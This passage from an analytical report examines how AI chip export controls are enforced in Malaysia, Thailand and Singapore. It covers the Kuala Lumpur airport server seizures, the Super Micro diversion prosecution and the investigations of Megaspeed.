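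In its guideline, MITI takes the broader view and tells exporters to submit the form whenever a chip meets the thresholds or they cannot tell whether it does. But the offense is a breach of section 12, and a defendant could argue that a Chinese internet company training a chatbot is not building weapons. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* raises the same doubt about sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

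MITI could remove the doubt by adding AI chips to the list of strategic items, which need a permit regardless of their use. In July 2025 it said it was considering this and described the existing permit requirement as a way to close gaps in the meantime. Almost a year later, customs officials still treated AI servers as unlisted.

A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $4.9 million). The maximums are half as large for someone who breaks the rule unknowingly. The top corporate fine is 38 percent of the value of the shipment customs seized in June 2026, whereas the US maximum is at least twice the value of a transaction. Malaysian authorities can also confiscate the goods, which would probably hurt a smuggler more than the fine.

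### What the permit leaves out

Malaysia controls exports of AI chips but requires no license to import them. On December 1, 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, who is now the trade minister, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

Officials cannot work out what is missing without a record of what arrived. Suppose a company imports 1,000 servers, installs 800 and ships the other 200 to China declared as ordinary electronics. An inspector at the data center would find 800 working servers and have no reason to expect more. Officials could catch the diversion only if they had an import record with serial numbers, or if a customs officer happened to open the right crates.

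As of November 2026, data centers also had no duty to tell the government who their users were. This is a particular problem in colocation, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Most also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. The tenant may have imported the servers itself and may rent them to others, so the operator's contract could name only the first company in a chain.

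Johari has acknowledged that some companies abused this arrangement by renting space in Malaysian data centers, importing chips legally and then shipping them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. A lease in a real data center would have given such a company a plausible delivery address to show its supplier.

The July 2025 permit does not cover renting out the chips, because the chips don't cross a border. If the industry estimate is even roughly right, renting is a much larger part of the Malaysian market than smuggling.

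### The airport seizures

On June 5, 2026, customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) put their value at RM52.9 million, about $13 million. The paperwork listed them as "computer components", and the shipper had planned to send them on to another Asian country. Customs seized the servers, summoned the freight forwarder and opened an investigation under section 12.

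Officers found another 30 servers in the same free trade zone on October 15. The shipment, worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million), was on its way from one Asian country to another (Associated Press, 2026). This time the declaration described the servers as electronic components. Each was worth roughly $400,000, more than twice as much as each of the June servers, which suggests newer or larger machines. Customs has not named the chips, the country they came from or their destination. A Malaysian company that handled the shipment was helping investigators, but the authorities had reported no arrests by October 28, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

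Customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and at least three others. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reported that all the seizures together were worth more than RM100 million. The June and October shipments alone come to RM102.4 million, so the others were probably much smaller.

These cases show that smugglers used Malaysia as a transit point after the permit took effect, and that customs can find AI servers shipped under a false description. They also suggest that losing $13 million of goods in June did not persuade the group to stop, or even to switch airports. The group may have continued because most of its shipments were getting through, or because more goods were already on the way.

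The detection rate, or the share of attempted shipments that are caught, cannot be calculated from the number of seizures alone. If customs caught 80 percent of attempts, five seizures would imply about six attempts. At 25 percent, roughly the share of smuggling that Epoch AI assumed investigators see, they would imply 20, and at 10 percent, 50. The five cases are also not independent, because after one seizure investigators can look for the same forwarder, warehouse or wording on other declarations. They may therefore catch most of one group's shipments while missing those of every other group.

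Trade figures give a very rough sense of scale. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differed by $3.2 billion over 2024 and 2025 combined. If the gap continued at the same rate in 2026, it would come to about $1.3 billion in ten months, and the roughly $25 million that customs seized would be just under 2 percent of that. But some of the gap may have innocent explanations, and goods that pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures.

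Officials announced what they had seized, but not how many consignments they had opened or what had led them to the warehouse. To estimate the detection rate properly, customs would have to open a random sample of transit cargo and record how many consignments contained undeclared AI servers. The sample would need to include seaports and land borders, since officers made the June and October seizures at the same airport. It would still miss servers that had already cleared customs and entered a data center.

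### Disclosure plans and a missing list of buyers

The scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, prompted a series of announcements in Malaysia in November 2026. On November 12 Johari said the government would write a disclosure requirement into law. According to Tom's Hardware, data center operators would have to report:

- how many AI chips they import
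- how much electricity they use
- where their facilities are
- who the operators and the large cloud customers are

Johari later limited the requirement to chips under US export controls. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill and expects to put it before Parliament in 2027.

A count of imported chips would provide important missing information, but power use is a poor way to check it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, though Tom's Hardware points out that neither necessarily draws that much in practice. Processors, storage, networking and cooling also use electricity. If the 72 servers seized in June held eight H100s each, their chips would draw at most about 0.4 megawatts. In a 100-megawatt data center, a change of 0.4 percent would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Power readings could reveal that a building supposed to be full of AI servers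 was nearly empty, but an inspector would have to count the machines to detect smaller losses. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

The government also asked for help identifying buyers. On November 30, Johari urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers and share its know-your-customer records, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. The next day he told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of importers. Weeks earlier he had said that Washington could always ask Malaysia to confirm where particular chips were, but that would be difficult if Malaysia did not know who had imported them.

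Nvidia and the US government may both lack a complete list, because most sales before November 2026 needed no US license and Nvidia's chips often reach buyers through server makers and distributors. The server makers' records may be more useful. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, used serial numbers to trace a rack found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Malaysia could ask every server maker for the same information and check it against its own import declarations.

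Meanwhile, the government told operators to follow US rules. On November 18, MITI was still seeking clarification from Washington and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Six days later, MITI said Malaysia's investment agency would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on BIS's Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

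By November 30, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, had told Parliament that the government had directed all operators using advanced chips "of five nanometres and below" to comply with the new US rule. An operator relying on that wording could misjudge which of its servers the rule covers, because nanometers refer to the manufacturing process, while the US thresholds depend on computing performance.

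### Malaysia's case

Malaysian politicians object to parts of this arrangement, partly over sovereignty, even as their government complies. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, Sim said Malaysia would conduct its own review of chip shipments under Malaysian law. An opposition member of Parliament, Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, asked whether Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States could oblige it to copy US sanctions on China. One article of the agreement deals with measures to match US import restrictions, and MITI has said Malaysia would have to act under it only on matters of shared concern. Another deals with alignment on export controls.

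The economic worry is about trade with China and investment in data centers. China was Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, with 17.7 percent of its trade. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Bankers told The Straits Times in November that about half of the financing deals for new data centers had stalled. But the cost to the economy may be modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that its worst case would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. In that case, data center operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

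Malaysian ministers also think the burden is unfair. Johari asked how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were, according to Head Topics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. Malaysia gains little from restricting China's access to computing power, yet it is expected to pay for inspections and accept lost business. Still, Malaysia could collect much of the missing information itself. It chose not to license imports, and it could require importers to declare AI servers and their serial numbers.

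Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also appealed to fairness, saying that Malaysia accepts US companies that invest there and make chips for their own country, and would not agree to bar Chinese companies from doing the same. This is a reasonable position on investment, but the US rule restricts access to advanced American chips and does not cover Chinese chip factories in Malaysia.

### Who could audit the data centers

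The Strategic Trade Secretariat is the most obvious candidate. It leads audit and interdiction teams and works with customs, the police and the maritime enforcement agency, according to MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025). It also has some experience auditing companies, because it reviews the internal compliance programs of exporters that want one permit for many shipments (MITI's *Strategic Trade Secretariat Division*, 2024).

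Its officers can access premises and computerized data, search and seize without a warrant, and question witnesses under *Malaysia Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text that became the Act. But the Act regulates exports, transit, transshipment and brokering. Officers could use these powers to look for servers that had left without a permit, though probably not to demand a routine list of tenants at a site where nothing was missing. Johari seemed to share this view when reporters asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said "I cannot see what law" would apply if a company buys chips for its own use in a data center.

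MITI has proposed changes to the Act that would help. They would strengthen officers' powers to examine documents and digital data during inspections, make end-use statements mandatory in permit applications and give enforcement powers to port and aviation officials, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2025). The ministry aimed for January 1, 2026, but in November 2025 the Secretariat still described the date as undecided. Even with these changes, the Act would mainly concern goods that cross the border.

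The Digital Ministry's bill could therefore be the better place for a duty to register tenants and admit auditors. If the bill let the Secretariat carry out the audits, the ministry would not need its own export investigators. Auditors would need the right to make scheduled visits as well as visits based on suspicion, to record serial numbers, and to see leases, bills and enough of the access logs to identify the main users. Tan, the MBSB analyst, recommends a secure and confidential reporting system, which would make operators less worried about exposing their clients.

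Staffing may be harder to fix than the law. The Secretariat lists job rotation, coordination between agencies and the use of customs data among its difficulties. In slides from about 2020, MITI also mentioned limited laboratory facilities and a need to train investigators. By then the Secretariat had evaluated 143 companies since 2012, fewer than 20 a year. Also auditing all 55 operating data centers every year would roughly quadruple the workload, and the audits would be more technical.

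A simple calculation gives an idea of the staff required. Suppose four auditors spend two weeks at each data center and another two weeks on preparation and the report, and each auditor works 44 weeks a year:

4 auditors × 4 weeks = 16 person-weeks per audit

55 × 16 ÷ 44 = 20 auditors

117 × 16 ÷ 44 ≈ 43 auditors, once all the approved projects are running

A small site with a single user might take a few days, while large sites with many tenants would take longer. The team would need people who can identify server hardware, read cloud usage records and trace company ownership. Mako considers a lack of this expertise, rather than of political will, the main constraint on many governments in the region. He notes that Chinese technology companies often own subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands. The US State Department has already helped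 the Secretariat offer a workshop on the chip directive, according to MITI's *Invitation to Outreach on the Strategic Trade Controller's Directive No. 1/2025*, but the workshop was for freight forwarders and the semiconductor industry, not data center auditors.

MITI would also have a conflict of interest because it is responsible for attracting investment. On the day Johari told Parliament that he did not know who was importing the chips, he also urged data center operators to go ahead with their projects. If the Secretariat published how many audits it carried out and how many sites failed, outsiders could at least see whether the ministry was being lenient with investors.

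Until a law passes, MITI must rely largely on what operators choose to tell it. In late November, it still had no details about their Chinese customers. Operators that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a US license, so BIS may learn who these customers are before the Malaysian government does.

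## Thailand's controls and the Super Micro server prosecution

Unlike Malaysia, Thailand had no export rule naming AI chips in March 2026. That month, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, the California server maker, with conspiring to send its servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, called the case by far the most significant crackdown on chip smuggling since the US controls began. Bloomberg's sources said the company was in Bangkok.

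Thailand is a plausible destination for large orders of AI servers. TikTok, Microsoft, Google and other companies have invested billions of dollars there as it has become a significant location for data centers, according to Statement's *SiamAI Denies Helping Circumvent US Export Restrictions* (2026). Its national cloud company, Siam AI, became the country's first official Nvidia Cloud Partner. In December 2024 Siam AI hosted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at an event on "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should run AI on its own data and hardware.

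### A weapons law that had not reached AI chips

Thailand's Trade Controls of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, dated April 30, 2019, implements UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control goods that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Act took effect on January 1, 2020, but the Ministry of Commerce did not issue the rules the Act needed for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, until 2021 (Rajah & Tann, *New Regulation on DUI Control Measure*, 2021).

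The ministry's Department of Foreign Trade runs the system. The department's *Export Control System in Thailand* lists the Customs Department as the enforcement agency and the Anti-Money Laundering Office as the agency for financing. It also lists licensing agencies, including the Office of Atoms for Peace, the Defense Industrial Department and the telecommunications regulator, whose work is closest to computing.

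According to *Thailand's Strategic Trade Control Regulatory Updates* (Mentes, 2025), the department can require licenses and ask exporters to certify their own goods. A compulsory end-use control applies where there is reasonable doubt about whether the buyer or intended use is linked to weapons of mass destruction. Internal compliance programs, which are companies' own procedures for screening customers, are voluntary.

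The first license requirement began on July 30, 2026, six and a half years after the Act came into force, and it covers only nuclear goods. Thailand's control list follows the European Union's, and Alvarez & Marsal (2025) counted 1,775 items on it in ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. Nuclear goods are in category 0, electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. The US entries 3A090 and 4A090 take their first digits from the same numbering. The department has indicated that it may add more categories to the requirement by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Thailand's Export Control Regime* (2026).

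Until it does, a company can send AI servers out of Thailand without a Thai export license. The department's director-general told MGR Online in *“พาณิชย์”ดีเดย์ 30 ก.ค. คุมสินค้าใช้ได้สองทางหมวดนิวเคลียร์ ต้องขออนุญาตส่งออก-ส่งกลับ* (2026) that even for nuclear goods, the first phase applies only to exports and reexports. It does not cover goods that only pass through a Thai port.

The end-use control could in theory fill the gap. ASEAN Access' *Exporters told to equip for weapons rule* reports that, while the department was preparing the control, officials said it would extend to transshipment and transit. But it applies only to suspected links with weapons of mass destruction, a weakness it shares with the section of Malaysian law behind Malaysia's permit. Thailand's watch list also covers only specific customs codes and currently carries no licensing or reporting duty of its own. Thai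 officials are not publicly known to have used the Act to stop AI chips.

If Thailand did extend licensing to computers, it would already have a workable procedure at the border:

1. The exporter classifies the goods in the department's online system by customs code and technical specifications.
2. If the goods meet the criteria, the exporter applies for a license and supplies an end-use statement from the customer.
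3. Before shipment, the exporter links the license to the invoice and gets a reference number.
4. Customs clears the goods only if the export declaration carries that number or a valid exemption.

Tying the license to customs clearance makes it hard for an honest exporter to forget one. A dishonest exporter can still choose the wrong customs code in the first step, much as the shippers at Kuala Lumpur airport described AI servers as components, so someone would have to open boxes to catch the deception. In the end-use statement, the customer promises only not to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction and not to reexport them in breach of the rules, so a Thai company could sign truthfully and still rent every chip to a Chinese customer. 3A090 and 4A090 are US control list entries, so a Thai list modeled on the EU's might not use the same performance thresholds.

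Commerce Minister Suphajee Suthumpun presented the licensing scheme as proof that Thailand is "a transparent, responsible nation with a strong control system", The Nation reported in *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports*, but that system had barely begun for AI chips.

### How Washington judged Thailand

The United States considered restricting chip sales to Thailand several times before it did so. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required permits from May 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. In July 2025, the Bangkok Post reported that Washington planned to curb AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of concerns about China. According to The Star, by May 2026 the United States had planned or considered controls on Thailand three times, including one draft rule specifically about smuggling, but had gone ahead with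 none.

In November 2026, BIS included Thailand in a new license requirement for five countries. BIS considers license applications case by case, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

Thailand's commerce ministry stressed that the rule was not a ban and said it would seek talks with Washington about the criteria and exemptions, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). The ministry was worried about investment in data centers and the AI industry, but pointed out that only 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States.

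The 0.7 percent figure is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure because the US rule applies to American technology wherever the factory is, and many AI servers come from Taiwan. A count of chip imports may also leave out complete servers, which have a separate customs code. Within about a week of the ministry's statement, Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other hardware partners to suspend deliveries of servers containing its advanced AI processors, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

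### The charges in United States v. Liaw

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, and it became public two days later. They charged three people:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer"

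The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. Prosecutors say the two had executives of a Southeast Asian company, referred to as Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repackaged them and sent them to China. Prosecutors say the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips and that nobody involved had a license to send them there.

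The indictment contains these dates, according to The Star and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026):

- October 2023: The scheme begins.
- April to June 2024: Company-1 brings in nearly $100 million of revenue for Super Micro in one quarter.
- October 2024: Super Micro's compliance team, concerned by the rapid growth, audits Company-1 and temporarily pauses shipments.
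- April 2025: The team pauses shipments again, but soon lifts the hold.
- Late April to mid-May 2025: At least $510 million of US-assembled servers go to China.
- August 2025: Super Micro reviews Company-1 again. Several days after its auditors visit, BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to the company.
- December 2025: A Commerce Department officer carries out a post-shipment verification.

The best-known figure in the case, $2.5 billion, is the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" went to China, but their public summary gives a dollar figure only for spring 2025, $510 million. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, which may be right but goes further than the summary.

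The prosecutors also do not give a total number of chips. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the average price behind Epoch AI's estimates, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers with eight chips each. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official who spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with $2.5 billion unless the official was counting whole racks or only part of the trade. The Manhattan prosecutors' version of the announcement quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead.

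If the period in spring 2025 lasted about three weeks, servers were allegedly leaving for China at a rate of $170 million a week. In the quarter that first worried the compliance team, Company-1 was bringing in less than $8 million a week. The surge came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Honest buyers also had a reason to hurry then, so a supplier could have found an innocent explanation for the surge.

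Each defendant was charged with one count of conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and one count each of conspiring to smuggle and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Selling to a Southeast Asian company generally required no license at the time, so the prosecutors' case depends on showing that the defendants knew the servers were going on to China. Prosecutors cite encrypted messages about how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to deliver them.

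### One guilty plea and two open cases

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to the three original charges and to conspiring to obstruct justice. The court plans to sentence him on September 8, 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. His plea establishes his own guilt and makes it much harder to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part or show how many of the servers reached China.

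Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). His trial was due to start in November 2026. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

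Accounts of Chang's legal status conflict. Prosecutors called him a fugitive in March. The Star reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but 聯合新聞網 wrote in October that he had yet to appear in court.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, a point the company emphasized in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The company has cut ties with all three men. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that they deceived the company too, and said in May that nobody else there was involved. Super Micro's independent directors hired a law firm and a consultancy to investigate the alleged conduct and the company's export compliance program. In August the company said the investigation had found that current senior management did not know of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was in senior management until he left.

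That same month, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including two from Super Micro and one from Nvidia, with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). No public evidence ties that case to Liaw's. If the Taiwanese charges hold up, illegal exports at Super Micro involved people beyond the three in the US indictment.

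### The reports about a Bangkok company

US prosecutors have not publicly identified Company-1 in the Liaw case. On May 8, 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that it was OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, and that some of the servers had allegedly gone to Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the account (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). US authorities had not charged OBON or Alibaba or publicly accused either of wrongdoing when the reports appeared.

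Bloomberg also had import records, compiled by a company called Big Trade Data, which show that OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro allegedly paused shipments to Company-1. The imports recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and had slowed again by the August review.

The fall in October 2024 is stronger evidence than the rise in April and May 2025, because it coincides with a hold on one particular customer. Many buyers would have increased their orders in those later months to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. The records support the claim that OBON was Company-1, but import data cannot show whether the servers later left Thailand.

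OBON has not commented. Bloomberg found that the phone number on OBON's website no longer worked, and its email went unanswered. When a Bloomberg reporter visited the company's official address, a member of the building's staff refused entry but confirmed that OBON employees worked there. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

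Siam AI faced questions because of its links to OBON. In a May 2024 press release, OBON described plans for a small data center in Bangkok that would enable it to launch Siam AI's cloud service. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, who runs Siam AI, was OBON's chief executive at the time. He told Bloomberg that he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on the suspicions about OBON. He also said that Siam AI was not involved and imported chips for its own use. Siam AI later said that it follows US export and reexport rules and does not share an office with OBON. One person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was among several suppliers of its servers. Buying servers from OBON would not in itself implicate Siam AI in smuggling.

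A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment. The case is awkward for the authorities because The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) describes OBON as a public partner of Thailand's National AI Strategy. The weapons law would also give Thai officials little basis for an investigation, since a company that sent AI servers to China in 2024 or 2025 needed no Thai license unless the chips were for weapons of mass destruction. Customs could still pursue a false export declaration.

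### Why the suppliers' checks did not identify the end user

According to prosecutors, Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 in 2024, reviewed it again in 2025 and twice stopped shipments. Each time the shipments resumed, until BIS asked for a hold in August 2025. The warning signs were visible, but the team relied on weak evidence to settle its doubts.

Much of it consisted of documents from people who wanted the sale to go through. Company-1 placed the purchase orders and supplied records naming itself as the end user. Prosecutors allege that its executives and the defendants prepared false records together. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the indictment also describes false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers. Even a genuine lease would have shown only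 that Company-1 had room for them, not whether it had installed them or who was using them.

The lease was still useful to request because a supplier can compare it with the size of the order. About 80,000 chips drawing 700 to 1,000 watts each would need 56 to 80 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. A landlord or electricity company could confirm whether a data center that large existed. Keeping expensive servers in a warehouse for months is also a reason for suspicion, since AI chips lose value as newer models come out.

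Prosecutors allege that the defendants and others deceived Super Micro's auditors and the Commerce Department officer into believing that servers already in China were still in storage. Even if the servers had been in storage, inspecting them there would not have identified the end user, because nobody was using them yet.

If the allegations are true, the compliance team also lacked independence, and people who profited from the sales could influence the audits, making them unreliable. Liaw sat on the board and ran business development, and prosecutors say he and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also say Chang helped arrange a "friendly" auditor and Company-1 paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August 2025 visit.

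BIS could not make a pre-license check because the sale to Company-1 needed no license. The only publicly known US government inspection took place in December 2025, about two years after the scheme allegedly began and four months after BIS had asked for the hold. By then Company-1 had bought most or all of the $2.5 billion in servers. Banks may have had useful information earlier, since the payments passed through financial institutions in New York. Morrison Foerster notes that banks and freight forwarders, as well as exporters, now face the risk of US enforcement.

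In a separate case from the same month, a supplier's questions had more effect. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly tried to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and send them to China. The servers' model number matches a Super Micro product, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

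In October 2023, prosecutors say, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company, including 600 with chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate that they were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order. When he asked the seller to include Zheng and Kelly in emails about a compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. The following month, the chips' manufacturer itself tried to verify the Thai end user but could not, and the sale fell through.

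The certificate did not stop that order. The sale collapsed only after the seller and the manufacturer looked for the Thai customer and could not find a convincing one. The certificate may help prosecutors now, because a signed false statement is evidence of intent. The manufacturer also had no salesperson with close ties to the buyer who could vouch for it. In the Liaw case, by contrast, the alleged conspirators included a co-founder of the supplier, Super Micro, and Company-1 had become Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer.

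Nvidia has cited a March 2026 case over a thwarted Thai scheme as evidence that its checks lead to prosecutions. But the buyers kept trying after one order was stopped. In April 2024, two months after the manufacturer's attempt at verification failed, English allegedly ordered 500 more servers from the same seller, using a new end-user certificate and the name of a different Thai company. That sale also failed, and prosecutors brought charges almost two years later.

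## Megaspeed and Singapore: a cloud company investigated in three countries

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was a more convincing customer than the Thai companies in those orders. It had its own servers in working data centers and reported revenue of $294 million for 2024. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia have all investigated whether its chips stayed where it said they would. By late November 2026, none had charged the company, which denies wrongdoing.

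### Who owns Megaspeed

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that it split from a Chinese gaming company the same year. On paper, it belongs to Swiftdata, a Singapore holding company whose sole shareholder is Megaspeed's chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong. When CNA's reporters visited Swiftdata's office in November 2026, nobody answered the door, and people working next door said the office was usually shut.

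Alice Huang was managing director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023, and company filings don't list her in any post after that. But Singapore's home affairs ministry says she was chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A supplier that checked the public register in 2024 would not have learned that she was still running the company.

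Megaspeed's accounts are also unusual. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, yet its 2024 cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investment, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Megaspeed therefore probably got most of its hardware on credit, or others paid its suppliers directly. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet group Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as collateral, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

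Ownership matters because a 2023 rule requires a license when the buyer has a Chinese headquarters or parent. The Apex loan does not settle whether Megaspeed is such a buyer, because a lender is neither a headquarters nor a parent. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, cited press reports that Megaspeed's executives mostly worked from China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. If BIS could show that they ran the company from China, many of its purchases could be illegal even if every server were still in Malaysia.

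### Billions of dollars of chips and too few known sites

Bloomberg reviewed trade records and found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The *New York Times* counted $4.8 billion from June 2024 to February 2026, according to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026). The hardware often came from sellers other than Nvidia. The *Times* had earlier found that most of the first $2 billion of chips for Malaysia came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Cotton's letter identifies the supplier as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

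Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. It put its own servers in other companies' data centres. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside 68.4 megawatts of capacity for Megaspeed at one Malaysian site. Speedmatrix rented another 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore operator, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*.

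These figures allow a rough check. At $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, $4.6 billion would buy about 148,000 chips:

148,000 × 700 to 1,000 watts ≈ 104 to 148 megawatts

That is more than the 86.4 megawatts at Bridge and DayOne, even without counting the rest of each server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials noticed a similar mismatch. But Megaspeed had other space, including in Indonesia and reportedly at a site in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, and some chips may have been waiting for installation. The calculation gives an inspector a reason to ask for a full list of sites, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

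Megaspeed also has a subsidiary in Thailand, but little is public about what it owns there, and no inspection of it is publicly known.

Many of the chips may have served Chinese customers without leaving Southeast Asia. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at the YTL site on Alibaba's behalf. YTL Power called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue." It said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity, which doesn't establish who was using the tenant's servers.

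### What the inspections found

On December 23, 2025, Megaspeed said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) and Nvidia had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months. It said they had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers. Public information about the visits gives that claim little support.

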